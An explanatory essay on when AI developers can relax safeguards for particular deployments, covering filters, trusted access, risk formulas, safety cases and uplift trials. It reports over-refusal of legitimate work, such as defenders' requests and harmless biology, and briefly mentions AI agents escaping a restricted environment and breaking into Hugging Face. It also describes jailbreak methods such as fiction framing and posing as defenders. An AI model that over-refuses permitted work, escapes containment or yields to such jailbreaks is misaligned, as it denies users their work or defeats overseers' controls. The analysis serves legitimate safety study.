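# Relaxing AI Safeguards for Specific Deployments Without Losing Protection

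## What safeguards do and what it means to relax one

A safeguard is any measure that reduces the chance or size of harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training that makes a chatbot decline to write ransomware. Others surround it, such as filters on what users type, identity checks, and records that staff can read afterwards. Developers apply most safeguards to all users alike, and most users mean no harm, so a safeguard strict enough to stop those who do will often obstruct the rest. A developer relaxes a safeguard by removing, weakening or narrowing it, for some uses or for all of them.

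Whether relaxing a safeguard is wise depends heavily on the deployment context, meaning who uses the system, for what, with which tools and data, and under whose supervision. A question about lethal doses of a heart drug is routine from a hospital pharmacist working in the hospital's own software, but its purpose is harder to judge when it comes from an anonymous account.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had given its "Mythos" class of models only to selected partners because the models were skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 9 June 2026 it released the first Mythos-class model for the general public, Claude Fable 5, with a new and very broad set of filters.

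### The layers a request meets

Safeguards start with the user's account. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences against people who open fraudulent accounts. For the most sensitive uses, developers also ask users to apply for access and show which organisation they work for.

Next, a classifier checks the request. A classifier is a smaller AI system that flags or blocks requests or answers in a restricted category. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Fable 5's classifiers review the stored memory of earlier chats, web search results and attached files as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

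If the request gets through, the model may still decline it, because developers train models to refuse requests such as those for malicious code or help with fraud. Developers can switch off a classifier for one customer fairly easily, but a trained refusal is part of the model, so changing it usually takes more training or a separate version.

Classifiers can also check the answer while the model writes it and stop it midway. Anthropic also uses a milder option, adding instructions behind the scenes that steer the model away from a harmful reply. Or the provider can use a fallback, which passes the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic sent its flagged requests on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told the user each time. It did the same with suspected distillation, the practice of collecting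 a model's answers to train a competing model.

Many models now also run code, browse the web and change files. Isolation limits what they can reach, for instance by keeping them in a closed environment with little or no internet access. It contains the damage from a bad action whatever the cause, including a model's mistake that no filter on requests would have caught.

The last layers work after the model has responded. Anthropic stores all traffic on its Mythos-class models for 30 days, partly because some attacks become visible only across many requests. A single post for a propaganda campaign, for example, looks like any other post. To find such patterns, Anthropic uses software to summarize individual conversations, then examines the summaries for each account. Staff can then warn the user or close the account. These steps can prevent further harmful answers, but they can't take back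 those the user already has.

### How filters fail

A false positive is a harmless request that a filter blocks. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reported that one Fable 5 user typed "Tell me about mitochondria" and got a refusal. A false negative is a harmful request that a filter lets through, as when a hacker describes an attack as an authorised security exercise and receives working code. Making a filter's classifier stricter reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and reducing both requires a better classifier.

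The hardest requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines. To make one, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The instructions are the same for someone who wants only the pathogen, and the text of the request may not show which of the two is asking.

How much a false negative matters depends on uplift, meaning how much the AI system adds to what a person could already do with other tools. A model that repeats a page from a textbook adds almost nothing. Anthropic had its models predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a step in designing gene therapies, and the Mythos-class models beat specialized protein software. That ability could help a gene therapist a good deal, but it could also help someone trying to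 design a dangerous virus.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, for example by wrapping a forbidden request in a piece of fiction. Anthropic reported that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 before release without finding a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. Within days of the release, according to CyberScoop, Amazon and another researcher said they had jailbroken the model, and the US government responded with export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily shut it off for all users. Anthropic had thought it likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could catch them before anyone used them at scale. Under this plan, the filter slows attackers down so that the developer has time to detect jailbreaks in the stored logs, so a developer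 who gives up the logs also gets less protection from the filter.

### Activity and protective effect

It is easy to count how often a safeguard blocks something. That count measures its activity. Its protective effect is the reduction in expected harm that it brings about, where expected harm is the chance of each possible harm multiplied by its size, summed over all of them:

protective effect = expected harm without the safeguard − expected harm with it

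The number of requests a safeguard blocks can be a poor measure of how much harm it prevents. In an invented example, Filter A blocks 10,000 requests a month, of which 50 are harmful. Of those 50, 45 come from people who find the same material elsewhere within the hour, so the filter stops only five. Filter B blocks 40 requests a month, including 20 harmful ones from people who can't get the material elsewhere. If the harms are of equal size, B prevents four times as much harm as A with 1/250 as many blocks. A safeguard may protect even when it shows no activity, because people who know that a provider keeps logs may take their plans elsewhere.

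*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges with an AI model from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from defenders, so every refusal was a false positive. The model refused 12.2% of requests overall, but 43.8% of those about system hardening (closing weaknesses before an intruder uses them) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. It refused none about reading system logs. Vocabulary was the best predictor of refusal. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the students had said they were defending.

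That last detail is less damning than it sounds, because an attacker can type the same sentence. A dataset without attackers also can't show how much harm the same refusals prevent elsewhere. But the pattern is a bad sign for protection as well as convenience, because a safeguard that reacts mainly to vocabulary stops a student who writes "payload" and may well miss a criminal who words the request blandly.

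A test of Fable 5 supports the same conclusion. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, gave it a set of graduate-level science questions with the fallback switched on, so that Opus 4.8 answered whatever the filters flagged. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports a score of 93.18%, or 55.56% if every flagged question counts as a failure. On more than a third of the test, then, the filters flagged a question that Opus 4.8, the weaker model, went on to answer correctly, so those blocks did not keep the answers from anyone. A fallback protects only where the stronger model would have given a dangerous answer that the weaker one cannot give.

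### The complaints of June 2026

Within hours of Fable 5's release, users began posting examples of requests its filters had caught. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, an article in Timothy Lee's newsletter Understanding AI, reported that asking "What is protein?" triggered a downgrade to the older model. The article called the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, complained that the model rejected anything even tangentially related to her field, including a request to read a blog post (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026, *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, TechCrunch). Other users filed bug reports about editing a résumé for a security job and about laboratory management software.

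Derya Unutmaz, an immunologist and cancer researcher at the Jackson Laboratory, told Mint that he could not get an answer even to the word "hello". He suspected his chat history, which was full of biology. He may have been right, since the classifiers read stored memory along with the new message. That explanation fits less well with a bug report in The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The person who wrote the report had also typed only "hello!" and said that no files or other project content were in the model's context.

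Anthropic did not dispute the general picture. It later explained that it had blocked almost all biology on purpose, because the alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise filter. It also pointed out that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure reflects most users' experience, but not necessarily that of the people who were complaining. A filter that covers most of biology may trigger all day for an immunologist and never for a novelist, so an average over all users hides how often it affects the people for whom a relaxation would matter.

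A separate dispute concerned AI research. Anthropic had planned to weaken Fable 5's answers to requests about building frontier language models without telling the user, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The secrecy drew more anger than the blocking did, and by the evening after the launch Anthropic had apologised and promised a visible fallback instead (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*; Understanding AI). Anthropic gave an engineering reason for the original plan in a statement reproduced on the blog of Willison, a software developer who writes about AI. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, it explained, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust, whereas a hidden one can be narrower. Making the safeguard visible therefore means more false positives, which Anthropic warned users to expect.

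Complaints resumed when the model came back at the start of July. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that users posted refusals to explain how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly, which appeared under a notice calling the safeguards "intentionally broad right now". Anthropic narrowed the biology filter in August.

### What over-blocking costs

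Most of these refusals wasted a few minutes, but some blocked users lose more. Anthropic found that Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, sped up parts of its own scientists' drug design work by about ten times. If that holds outside the company, a researcher the filter sends back to an older model loses much of that gain, and patients may wait longer for a treatment. A clinician sent back to the older model also gets a weaker second opinion on a hard case. It is reasonable to infer that delays like these lead to deaths, though there is no documented count yet, and a developer who leaves those deaths out will understate the harm of every safeguard.

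In July 2026 an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Leading US models declined to help the company's staff analyse the attack, so the staff turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and research fellow at King's College London, argued in the article that restricting defenders while attackers can still get capable models puts defenders at a disadvantage. The case supports his argument, because the refusals slowed the analysis, and a slower analysis leaves security holes open for longer. It also casts some doubt on how much such refusals protect against attacks, because an attacker could have downloaded GLM-5.2 too.

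This does not mean developers should remove the filters. CNA also noted that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models by posing as defenders, and Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, wanted developers to control who gets which capabilities rather than simply remove the guardrails. That seems right to me, but it leaves open how to tell a safe change from a reckless one.

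### Four ways to relax a safeguard

A developer can narrow a filter for everyone, as Anthropic did with biology in August. All users benefit, and nobody has to prove who they are. However, attackers get the same wider access, so the newly permitted requests must be ones that would give them little uplift.

Developers can exempt a vetted group from a filter while keeping it in place for the public, an arrangement they usually call trusted access. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic at first gave it to a small number of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Safety then depends on the vetting and on whether anyone else can use an approved user's account.

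Replacing one safeguard with another is common when a customer has its own duties. A bank may insist on zero data retention, meaning the provider does not store the bank's requests or the answers, and offer to keep and review the logs itself. The bank's staff would then have to notice what the provider's staff would have noticed, but they could not see patterns that appear only across several customers.

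Developers switch safeguards off for testing because a filter that blocks every hacking request also hides how well the model can hack. Kumari recounts in *Decoded* that OpenAI had reduced some protections for such a test when its models escaped their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face. When the filters are off, developers have to rely mostly on isolation to prevent harm.

For all four changes, the question is whether expected harm stays as low as it was before. A developer can sometimes keep it there with a compensating control, a measure that it adds or strengthens to make up for the safeguard it relaxes. In that deployment context, the control must prevent at least as much expected harm as the relaxation allows. If the old safeguard was preventing almost no harm there, the developer may not need a compensating control. A drop in complaints or blocked requests can't show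 that expected harm has stayed as low, because both would also drop after a relaxation that let serious harm through.

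## Estimating the risk of one particular deployment

A developer may call a customer "low risk" because it is a hospital or a well-known security company. That judgement concerns the customer's character, and it leaves out much of what determines expected harm. To check whether a relaxation would keep expected harm as low as before, the developer can split the judgement into quantities and estimate each one:

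expected harm per year = number of users × share who are bad × share of serious attempts that get through × uplift × size of harm

Bad users are people with access who mean harm, whether they work for the customer or have stolen an account from someone who does. The formula assumes that each makes one serious attempt a year. Uplift here is how much the model's help raises the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the size of harm is the damage a successful attempt does.

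The share of attempts that get through is easy to underestimate. A filter test may measure the share of harmful requests that the filter misses, but a determined person sends more than one. If a filter misses 2% of requests and each try is independent, someone who sends 50 reworded versions has a 64% chance of getting at least one through. To measure the failure rate for whole attempts, the developer has to use testers who keep trying.

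### A group with 2,000 seats

The numbers in this example are invented. A vetted group has 2,000 accounts, one per person. One person in 100,000 is malicious, so the developer should expect 0.02 malicious users in the group. Outsiders steal 0.5% of the accounts in a year, which adds 10 thieves and brings the total to 10.02 bad users. The filter misses 2% of serious attempts.

| Arrangement | Expected bad users a year | Share who get through | Bad users who get through |
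|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on, ordinary login | 10.02 | 2% | 0.20 |
| Filter off, ordinary login | 10.02 | 100% | 10.02 |
| Filter off, stronger login | 0.22 | 100% | 0.22 |
| Filter off, stronger login, monitoring | 0.22 | 50% | 0.11 |

With the filter on, about one bad user gets through every five years, or 0.2 a year. If the developer removes the filter and does nothing else, ten get through every year. A stronger login, such as a physical security key, cuts theft to 0.01% of accounts. That leaves 0.2 thieves and the same 0.02 malicious staff a year, which nearly makes up for the missing filter. Monitoring that stops half of the remaining bad users lowers the total to 0.11 a year, a little over half the rate with the filter on.

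Theft accounts for 10 of the 10.02 bad users, so a perfect background check on every member of the group would lower the total only to 10. The total depends much more on how well members protect their passwords than on whether they are good people with a good purpose, which is what a developer is likely to think of vetting first.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company examines the legitimacy and information security of organisations that want an exemption from its weapons filters. It also pays outside firms to watch for leaked API keys (the codes that let software use an account), and particularly for markets in keys from exempt organisations.

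The table makes the relaxation look better by comparing it with a weak alternative. The developer could have introduced the stronger login and kept the filter, which would let through only 0.0044 bad users a year. The relaxed arrangement lets through 0.11, or 25 times as many. Whether the developer should care depends on how much work the group loses because of the filter, which the table leaves out.

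### Changing the assumptions

Nobody knows what fraction of the 2,000 security staff are malicious. The table below therefore shows how far each assumption can change, with the others held fixed, before the relaxed arrangement with both new controls lets through more bad users than the original filter did.

| Assumption | Value in the example | The relaxation is worse if the true value is |
|---|---|---|
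| Malicious members | 1 in 100,000 | above about 1 in 9,600 |
| Yearly theft with the ordinary login | 0.5% | below about 0.27% |
| Yearly theft with the stronger login | 0.01% | above about 0.019% |
| Bad users whom monitoring stops | 50% | below about 9% |
| Serious attempts that the filter misses | 2% | below about 1.1% |

The answer stays the same even if the guess about malice is wrong by a factor of ten, or if monitoring performs far worse than hoped. It is much more sensitive to the login, which has to cut theft at least 26-fold. If the login cuts theft only tenfold, 0.51 bad users a year get through even with monitoring, two and a half times as many as before. A developer with a limited budget for checking its assumptions should check the theft figures first.

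The assumptions can also depend on each other. An account without a filter is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one, so removing the filter may itself raise the theft rate. An estimate based on past thefts from filtered accounts would then be too low.

Neither table includes uplift or size of harm, which are the hardest quantities to estimate. They cancel out of the comparison if they are the same with the filter on and off, but they may differ somewhat. In a public challenge that Anthropic ran on an earlier filter, testers tried to extract answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. On seven of the eight, the successful jailbreaks produced less detailed answers on average than a model without safeguards. On one question, the jailbreaks scored 6.0 and the model without safeguards scored 9.6. Anthropic thinks much of the gap arose because testers moved on as soon as an answer passed.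 Still, if a filter halves the value of the answers that get past it, its 0.20 in the example falls to 0.10, which is below the relaxed arrangement's 0.11.

### Three standards for an acceptable result

An estimate still needs a standard to compare it with. Developers use at least three, and they can disagree about the same deployment.

One standard is that a change must cause no more harm than before. Under a version of this standard in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), when the company makes lasting changes to the protections it has described in public, it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that they do not significantly increase risk. Anthropic's plans from October 2024 applied similar reasoning to individual partners, and described vetting as a compensating control when a partner needed adjusted safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk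 framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, provided that overall risk does not rise.

This standard needs the fewest numbers because uplift and size of harm mostly cancel out. Its weakness is that it takes the existing level of risk as given, so if the old filter was poor, almost any replacement passes.

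Another standard sets a fixed limit on harm, regardless of how much harm there was before. Anthropic's original 2023 policy roughly followed this standard. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy specified the protections needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable at each level of capability, and Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

With a fixed limit, the developer has to estimate the difficult quantities. Suppose, in the seat example, that the model's help raises an attempt's chance of success by one in a thousand and that a success does $10 million of damage. Expected harm is then about $2,000 a year with the original filter and $1,100 in the relaxed arrangement. The relaxation nearly halves the harm but would still fail a limit of $1,000.

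The remaining standard is whether benefits exceed harms. Anthropic's current policy requires it to explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks it has identified, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concluded in February that its development and deployment of AI "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Of the three standards, only this one counts the delayed drug research and unfinished security work that a strict filter causes.

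It can also approve too much. Removing the filter from the 2,000 seats with no new controls would cause about $100,000 of expected harm a year. If the group gains $150,000 of working time, the benefits exceed the harms, even though a better login could have prevented nearly all of the harm. The people who gain are also different from the people who are harmed. A developer using this standard should compare the relaxation with the best alternative as well as with doing nothing, and should say who bears the risk. Averages like these also give the same weight to a tiny chance of an irreversible disaster as to a larger chance of a repairable loss.

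### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic's current policy took effect on 8 July 2026. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, the company promises to maintain or improve a package of protections it introduced in 2025. These include filters at least as robust as the original ones, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

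The policy's more general test is that a developer should make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using or stealing its models. Anthropic recommends this test for the whole industry and expects to meet it, but does not guarantee that it will. The recommendation dates from a February 2026 rewrite of the policy that separated what Anthropic would do regardless of competitors from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic reasoned that if only careful companies paused, careless ones would set the pace of development.

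Anthropic can therefore justify a decision partly by marginal risk, the danger its models add to what other companies' models already pose. Normally the chief executive and a designated risk officer approve the risk assessment. When marginal risk plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, updated in April 2025, says the company will not deploy models with certain dangerous capabilities until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the associated risks of severe harm. This reads as firmer than a recommendation, but much depends on what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the update, approves of the general direction of the misuse safeguards but objects that the required level of assurance is very unclear.

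OpenAI's rule may soon change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs. OpenAI was still using the framework's thresholds two weeks later, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which triggered a requirement for stronger safeguards. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

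Neither company's rule gives a number for deciding whether 0.11 bad users a year is acceptable. Other AI companies' policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published policies of twelve AI companies against practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. The review also warned that when companies measure risk relative to their competitors, they can all lower their standards together.

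Anthropic left the number out of its 2025 report, arguing that nobody can yet quantify the risk of AI-assisted weapons in a way grounded in real-world statistics. It took a qualitative approach instead, which was to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. The point about statistics is fair, but a developer that makes no estimate still has to decide whether a particular customer may have the filter off, and in doing so it assumes some rate of theft and some level of uplift. Writing these guesses down at least lets other people identify the bad ones.

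### A safety case, step by step

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, takes this definition from the UK Ministry of Defence and describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the dangerous skill. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model has the skill and argues that safeguards keep people from exploiting it. A developer with a sound inability case can relax a filter with little added risk, because the model lacks the skill that the filter guards against. A developer that relies on a control case has to make the argument again each time it removes a safeguard.

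*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer. The developer first sets a limit on the expected large-scale harm from its model, then narrows the threat to something it can test. The attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

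Next, experts write a set of harmful requests that such a person would need the model to answer. A red team, which the developer pays to get past its safeguards, works through the set while the developer records how long each member takes. The developer grades every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Real account bans would keep interrupting the test, so the developer instead tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty. The penalty is the time a separate team takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

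Anthropic's chemical weapons challenge gives a rough idea of how long it takes to beat a filter. Of the 339 people who got past the filter on the first question, only four got past it on all eight. Each needed at least 33 hours, and their average was 50. Anthropic cautioned that the filters it deployed were smaller and tuned to produce fewer false positives, so they might be easier to beat.

The developer then has to turn hours into risk. Clymer and colleagues do this with a model of attackers' patience:

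R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

R is the expected harm per year, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days of work, and f(t) describes how many days attackers are willing to put in. The developer calculates R without the model and again with the protected model. The difference is the harm the model adds.

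Safeguards enter the calculation as delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, and evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days, then

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

With the safeguard, an attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone making 10 requests a day to an unprotected model would have a 5% chance of success after 30 days. If getting those 300 requests past the filter takes another 60 days, the attacker reaches 5% only on day 90. The safeguard protects because many people willing to work on a project for one month will give up before three.

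The calculation assumes that no attempt succeeds in under two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts per year are spread evenly over time, and that one attempt does not affect another. It also assumes that the model changes the risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, that attackers ask for the same things in the same order as they would without safeguards, and that they make a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from making more. Clymer and colleagues concede that some of these assumptions are false, but they argue that a developer can choose its figures so that the errors overstate the risk. The fixed number of attempts looks especially doubtful when safeguards are relaxed, since an unfiltered account may tempt people who would not otherwise have tried.

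Because new jailbreaks appear after release, the imaginary developer keeps its red team working. It commits to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month of a forecast that risk will cross the limit. To test whether a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak. In their example, risk took three months to cross the limit because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The one-month figure is arbitrary, though, and the example gives no reassurance about harm that comes quickly, since someone who needs only one working piece of malicious code may have it within hours. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem.

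Finally, the developer combines its claims into one argument. It claims that the threat it tested is the only one through which the model could push risk over the limit. It also claims that its tests err on the side of overstating risk, because the requests are representative, the red team is more skilled than real novices, and the model behaves in testing as it does in use. The last two claims are that the forecast risk for the coming month stays below the limit and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

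That last claim is false for anyone with an exempt account. For them, E(r) falls to almost nothing, so the main delay for an attacker is the time it takes to get such an account. If an attacker can buy a leaked key in an afternoon, the 50 hours that a skilled tester needs to beat the filter offer little protection. The developer should have someone try to obtain an exempt account by theft or deception, and compare the time this takes with the time needed for a jailbreak. If getting the account is faster, the relaxation has weakened protection against the public as well as against the vetted group.

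Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and they warn that developers who exaggerate every risk will raise false alarms. The method is probably most useful for showing which input the conclusion depends on, as the break-even table did for theft.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Uplift is one of the most uncertain of those inputs, and few experiments have measured it with people doing physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial in biology. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to work with either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The providers' safety classifiers were off, so the trial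 measured roughly what a novice could get from an unfiltered account.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was a type used in gene therapy. They received a goal, safety training, a stocked laboratory and an inventory that included irrelevant chemicals, but nobody taught them the methods. They could try as often as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

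The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain.

Other results leaned towards the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other, though this difference too fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers also broke the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. Pooling the data, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

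This does not prove that the models added nothing. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. For the three core tasks together, the central estimate was a 1.32-fold increase, and the upper end of the range was 2.35. Applied to the internet group's 6.6%, these add about 2 and 9 percentage points. A developer that wants to avoid underestimating the risk should use the larger figure in the risk formula.

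Novices also do much better with AI on tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI models raised novices' accuracy on a set of biology tests from about 5% to over 17%. This is compatible with the laboratory result because a model can give a correct protocol to someone who still contaminates the cells, and the novices in the laboratory often could not tell when the model had recommended the wrong DNA fragment.

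Experts can often tell good answers from bad ones, which is the main reason not to apply the trial's results to a vetted group of biologists. Hong and colleagues point out that trained researchers can ask precise questions, discard bad answers and fit good ones into work they already know how to do. Experts also have the hands-on skill that the novices lacked, so a model that supplies missing knowledge may help them more. The same applies to a thief with a biology degree who gets into one of the group's accounts.

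Models have also changed since the trial. Most participants' work relied on systems from the first half of 2025, and GPT-5 became available only on day 28. Hong and colleagues advise against using their results as a worst-case estimate for the most capable models. A developer deciding whether to lift a biology filter from a newer model, such as one in the Mythos class, would need uplift figures for that model, measured with people who have the skills of the users it plans to exempt and the thieves it expects.

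## Deciding how much caution irreversible harm requires

A developer that lifts a biology filter based on uplift figures may later find that the figures were too low. Restoring the filter and paying for the damage can correct that mistake only if the resulting harm is repairable. The developer therefore has to estimate the expected harm, how much of it people could reverse, and how quickly.

### Harm, information and decisions

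A harm is irreversible if nobody can undo it, as with a death or the release of a contagious pathogen. Giving out information is also irreversible, because once a model has given someone working malicious code or a laboratory protocol, nobody can take it back and the person can pass on copies. But the information does no damage until somebody uses it. A decision is irreversible if the developer can't go back to the earlier arrangement. Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a request into an answer, is irreversible because anyone may keep a copy, whereas a developer that serves the model from its own computers can switch off access.

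A reversible decision can still cause irreversible harm. Suppose a developer lifts a filter for a customer, and that night a thief gets into one of the customer's accounts and obtains instructions for making a virus more contagious. When the developer notices three days later, it can restore the filter in minutes and stop the next thief, but the first one already has the instructions.

Reversibility is also a matter of degree. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests asking how much it would cost to reverse an effect instead of classifying it as reversible or irreversible. Leaked attack code loses much of its value once the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. The nearest equivalent for a new virus is a vaccine, which takes far longer, and people die in the meantime. Leaked information about software flaws is therefore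 often easier to recover from than leaked information about pathogens, though not for a hospital that criminals attack before the fix arrives.

Irreversible harm calls for special caution only if it is also serious. Sunstein points out that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, yet nobody takes special precautions to prevent it.

### What waiting is worth

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gives the standard economic argument for delaying a permanent decision. Its example is a redwood forest that the authorities can either preserve or open to loggers. If they allow logging now, they can't get the forest back, but if they preserve it, they can still allow logging later. When they don't know how much the forest will be worth, preserving it has extra value because they may learn something that changes their minds. *Uncertainty, Learning,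 and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) credits the economist Henry with the same result, also in 1974.

The argument also applies to safeguards. In an invented example, relaxing a safeguard earns 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that the relaxation is dangerous and causes a single loss of 150. The developer has three choices.

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
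|---|---|---|
| Relax irrevocably now | 20 − 10% × 150 | 5 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, relax only if safe | 90% × 10 | 9 |
| Run a limited trial, then relax fully only if safe | 10 + 90% × 10 − 10% × 15 | 17.5 |

Relaxing at once has a positive expected value, so a developer that considered only that choice would go ahead. Waiting is worth nearly twice as much, even though the developer gives up all of the first period's earnings. The trial is worth the most because the developer gets those earnings, learns the same thing as it would by waiting, and in this example can lose at most 15.

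These figures assume that a trial earns as much as a full relaxation, that 10 now is worth the same as 10 later, and that the developer knows the 10% and the 150. The first assumption matters least, because a trial that earned only 5 in the first period would still be worth 12.5.

The most important assumption is that the developer learns something by waiting. If it learns nothing, it faces the same gamble a period later with half the earnings left, which is worth 10 − 15 = −5. Never relaxing the safeguards would be better, at 0, and relaxing them at the start would have been better still, at 5. Partial learning gives a value between those of learning nothing and learning everything. If a study detects a real danger with probability q and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 9 − 14 × (1 − q), which exceeds 5 only if q is above about 71%. A developer that postpones a decision for a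 study likely to miss the danger therefore gives up earnings for little benefit.

The trial's value depends on its worst loss being small. If a trial could cause the full loss of 150, its value would drop from 17.5 to 4, below even that of the irrevocable relaxation. The developer could end such a trial only after the loss had happened, so ending it would give up the second period's earnings without avoiding the loss. Being able to withdraw a relaxation has value only if the developer can do so before most of the harm occurs.

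A trial may also be too short or too small to reveal a rare danger. In the earlier example, the expected number of malicious people among the 2,000 security staff was 0.02. Even a trial that covered all of them would have about a 98% chance of including no malicious person, so the developer would learn almost nothing from a year without incidents about what such a person could do. Trials measure frequent, modest harms well, but for rare, severe ones the developer has to learn from deliberate attacks under controlled conditions, such as attacks on the filter by paid testers.

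Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved their result for simple cases, including all-or-nothing choices. A developer can also choose how far to relax a safeguard, for instance by exempting 50 accounts or 5,000. Later economists argued that the result often fails for such choices. Narain and colleagues replied that it holds widely for these choices too and that the real exceptions are unusual. One exception, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, arises when the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

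### Sunstein's argument for extra caution

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein argued that regulators who face an irreversible harm, and don't know how large or likely it is, should accept some loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. He called this the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. For a developer, that loss is the users' work that the filter blocks while it stays on.

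A companion principle for catastrophes tells regulators to take special precautions against the worst cases. Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, defends it partly on the grounds that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss affects an expected value, and that politicians put off precautions whose burdens are immediate and whose benefits come much later. AI developers are under similar pressure, because they hear complaints about a filter from the day of release but get no reports of an epidemic it prevented.

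He also relies on the difference between risk, where people can assign probabilities to the outcomes, and uncertainty, where they can't. The 10% in the example was invented, and a developer may have no sound basis for any figure when it asks whether a model's help will lead to a pandemic. It is then reasonable to pay attention to the worst case. But a rule about worst cases needs some limit, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any relaxation to a disaster. The developer should at least be able to describe the steps from the newly permitted answers to the catastrophe and say which steps the model makes easier.

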